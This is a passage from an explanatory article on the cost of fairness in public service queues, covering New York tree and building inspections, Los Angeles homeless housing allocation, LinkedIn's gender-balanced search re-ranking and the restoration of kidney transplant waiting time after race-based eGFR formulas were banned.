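| Policy | Total cost, 2019 | Inequality, 2019 | Total cost, 2022 | Inequality, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Most equal | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Balanced | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

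Every policy beat current practice on both measures in 2019 and 2022. The most equal policy cost 12.8% more than the most efficient one in 2019, but the balanced policy was nearly as equal and cost about 1% more than the most efficient one. The balanced policy changed each borough's share of inspections by at most 2.4 percentage points, so changing which incidents were inspected first probably produced much of the improvement.

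Under the balanced policy, inspectors would visit 10% of pruning requests in the Bronx, down from 85%. In Queens, they would inspect 11% of reports of roots damaging pavements and sewers, down from 64%. In return, they would reach at least 95% of hazards in every borough, compared with between 70% and 86% before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each type of report gets. When Liu and Garg gave every type the same weight, the policies still reduced inequality, but their overall cost was 2% to 3% higher than that of the city's actual practice.

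They also tested a single citywide team, which lowered the total cost by only about 5% compared with the best borough-based policy. With 25% more inspections, the trade-off between cost and equality became much smaller, as the model predicts. The study leaves out 2020, when a tropical storm caused a surge of requests, and it compares boroughs, not racial or income groups. As of the paper's latest version, the city had not adopted any of these policies.

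### Complaints about buildings

*Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of fairness in another New York service, the Department of Buildings, which must decide which complaints about boilers, cranes or cold flats are urgent. The paper found that the department's current method correctly escalates a smaller share of complaints from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods than from the richest fifth, even when the complaints are equally severe.

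They trained software by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and earns points for good results. The software gained points for speed and lost them for cost and for any gap between richer and poorer areas in the rate of correct escalation. One version trained with the gap penalty came close to parity across income groups and handled 4% to 7% fewer complaints. Software trained without that penalty narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

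These programs are prototypes. In one area of work, the learned rules failed on 2020 data that had not been used to learn them, and for lift complaints none beat the city's existing rule. Aldridge and colleagues regard their 4% to 7% as consistent with a small cost of fairness in Liu and Garg's work, but Liu and Garg call the full trade-off substantial.

The paper also estimates need incorrectly. Poorer areas report fewer of their problems, so Aldridge and colleagues use duplicate complaints to estimate how many problems each area has. If 100 complaints include 50 duplicates, they describe 50 problems, but the paper's formula gives 200. Areas where residents complain most often about each problem would therefore look neediest. The paper lists this adjustment as future work, though, so the 4% to 7% may not depend on it.

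### Homes for homeless people

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues propose replacing the VI-SPDAT's cut-offs in Los Angeles with an estimate of how much each kind of housing would help each person. The software predicts the person's chance of staying out of homelessness for two years with each kind, then subtracts a penalty that reflects how scarce that kind is. The person joins the waiting list for the kind with the highest result.

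Suppose a rule subtracts 5 points from a person's chance of a good outcome with a rent subsidy and 25 points from their chance with a permanent home, then picks the option with the highest result. One person has a 55% chance without housing, 65% with a subsidy and 90% with a permanent home. The results are 55, 60 and 65, so this person joins the list for a permanent home. Another person has chances of 70%, 80% and 85%. The results are 70, 75 and 60, so this person joins the subsidy list.

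Tang and colleagues trained the software on people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. They estimated that 62.5% would have stayed out of homelessness under the new policy, compared with 59.5% under the actual allocation. That is about 500 more people a year with the same amount of housing.

Compared with the actual allocation, the basic version gave black people slightly fewer permanent homes relative to white people. A second version required minority groups to be at least as likely as white people to get each kind of housing, and the estimated success rate stayed at 62.5%. In these data, the most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most. Where that isn't the case, prioritizing the people who would benefit most might neglect those in the worst condition.

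The gain is an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people with different housing. In the records, someone counts as housed if they don't return to a shelter or meet an outreach worker again, so a person who slept rough in another county would count as a success. The second version sets different prices for different racial groups, which would be hard to defend under American limits on using race to order people.

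### LinkedIn's re-ranked searches

In 2018, LinkedIn began re-ranking the results recruiters saw so that the mix of men and women at the top matched the mix among all candidates who met the search criteria. This is a well-known early example of changing a ranking after the software has scored people. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), by Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, describes the method.

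If 40% of the matching candidates were women, the first three places had to include at least one woman, the first five at least two and the first ten at least four. LinkedIn's software filled each place with the highest-scoring candidate who kept the list within these limits. This method is simpler than computing a ranking that meets an exposure constraint, and it makes no allowance for chance. In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without harming the business measures that LinkedIn tracked. The result describes who appeared in the lists and doesn't show whether hiring changed.

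Later research found that the benefit depends on the people reading the list. Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju (2021) ran a simulated hiring study with data from TaskRabbit, a site for casual work. They found that fairer rankings generally helped underrepresented candidates get chosen, but the effect varied widely with the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

Re-ranking also requires data on which group each person belongs to. Avijit Ghosh, Ritam Dutt and Christo Wilson (2021) tested re-ranking with groups guessed by software and found that wrong guesses can make the final ranking unfair. They advised developers not to use such guesses unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

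### Giving kidney patients their time back

Correcting the software doesn't restore waiting time that people have already lost. American kidney transplant waiting lists are the clearest case of an operator restoring it. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a lower number means worse function. Patients can start to build up waiting time once the estimate falls to 20 or they start dialysis. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the older formulas gave black patients a higher number than other patients of the same age and sex with the same test result. A black patient whose number should have been 20 might have had 23, and would have had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

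The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant waiting list, banned race-inclusive formulas for estimating kidney function (eGFR) from July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find black patients whom the formulas had disadvantaged and backdate their waiting time, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. In the first year, 13,528 patients had waiting time restored, with a median gain of 1.7 years per listing, according to the *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). A quarter of the corrected listings gained more than 2.9 years. By the report's date, 2,709 of these patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor, though some of them would have received one anyway.

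The policy's effect is harder to estimate. The official *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the chance of receiving a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list.

| Patients | Joined in the year before the formula ban | Joined in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
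| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The chance of a transplant rose by 3.2 percentage points for black patients, but it rose just as much for Asian patients, whom neither policy targeted. Total transplants also increased by about 11% from the two years before the ban to the two years after it, so part of the gain came from a larger supply of kidneys.

A study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues gives better evidence on the restored waiting time. It linked the policy to higher transplant rates among black patients, HealthDay (2026) reports. The journalist Nancy Lapid puts the increase at 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of black candidates, with no significant change for other patients. By June 2025, 21,119 black patients had moved up the lists.

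The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that nobody else waited longer. Black patients hold about 30% of listings. Even if all the extra kidneys would otherwise have gone to other patients, those patients received only about 2.3 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings, a drop that a study could easily miss.

The correction also depends on old medical records. Only 32% of black candidates' listings had waiting time restored in the year studied, according to the University of Colorado Anschutz medical campus. Many of the rest may not have qualified, but a patient who had few blood tests might have been unable to prove a delay. Howell counted 781 requests that OPTN had not processed, some because dates or test results were missing.

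OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) announced updated requirements that hospitals have had to meet since September 2025. The OPTN proposal would make hospitals tell patients whether they qualify and what came of any request. Restoring waiting time doesn't settle legal claims. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a black veteran sue over a delay that he blames on inflated kidney scores.

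### After the correction

An operator should measure the gap again whenever the load changes, because a correction that works in a quiet month can fail in a busy one. Storms can increase New York's tree requests tenfold, so a policy that Liu and Garg tested on ordinary weeks needs a separate test for emergencies. New software, staff cuts and changes in who applies are also good reasons to repeat the audit.

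The operator also needs to count people who leave the queue and cases that staff close without serving anyone. Liu and Garg point out that if an agency cares only about shortening its longest recorded delays, its best policy is to discard old requests. An office can also improve its record against a response-time target by marking late cases as withdrawn, so it should report results for everyone who joined the queue, broken down by group.

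A correction can narrow the gap between two groups while making a third wait longer. Suppose it cuts Group B's average wait from 40 days to 25 while Group A's stays at 10. The gap has halved, but Group C, a small group left out of the comparison, may now wait 50 days instead of 20. The operator should therefore compare each group's wait before and after the change, and do the same for each type of request. That check would have shown how the tree policies affect people who ask for pruning.

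Software that learns from its own results needs another safeguard, because if inspectors rarely visit an area, they record few faults there, and the next version will rank the area lower still. Aldridge and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of low-priority complaints to break this loop. They also recommend checking monthly for gaps by income and race, and suspending the software if the gaps exceed a preset limit or if it finds fewer faults than the old method over 60 days.

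Some corrections also lose their effect over time. OPTN scheduled checks for six months, one year and two years after the formula ban. In 2026 HCPLive reported that the gains for black kidney patients had stalled and transplant rates had begun to fall again. Experts in the article pointed to barriers that keep patients off the waiting list, and restoring waiting time can't help patients who never join it.
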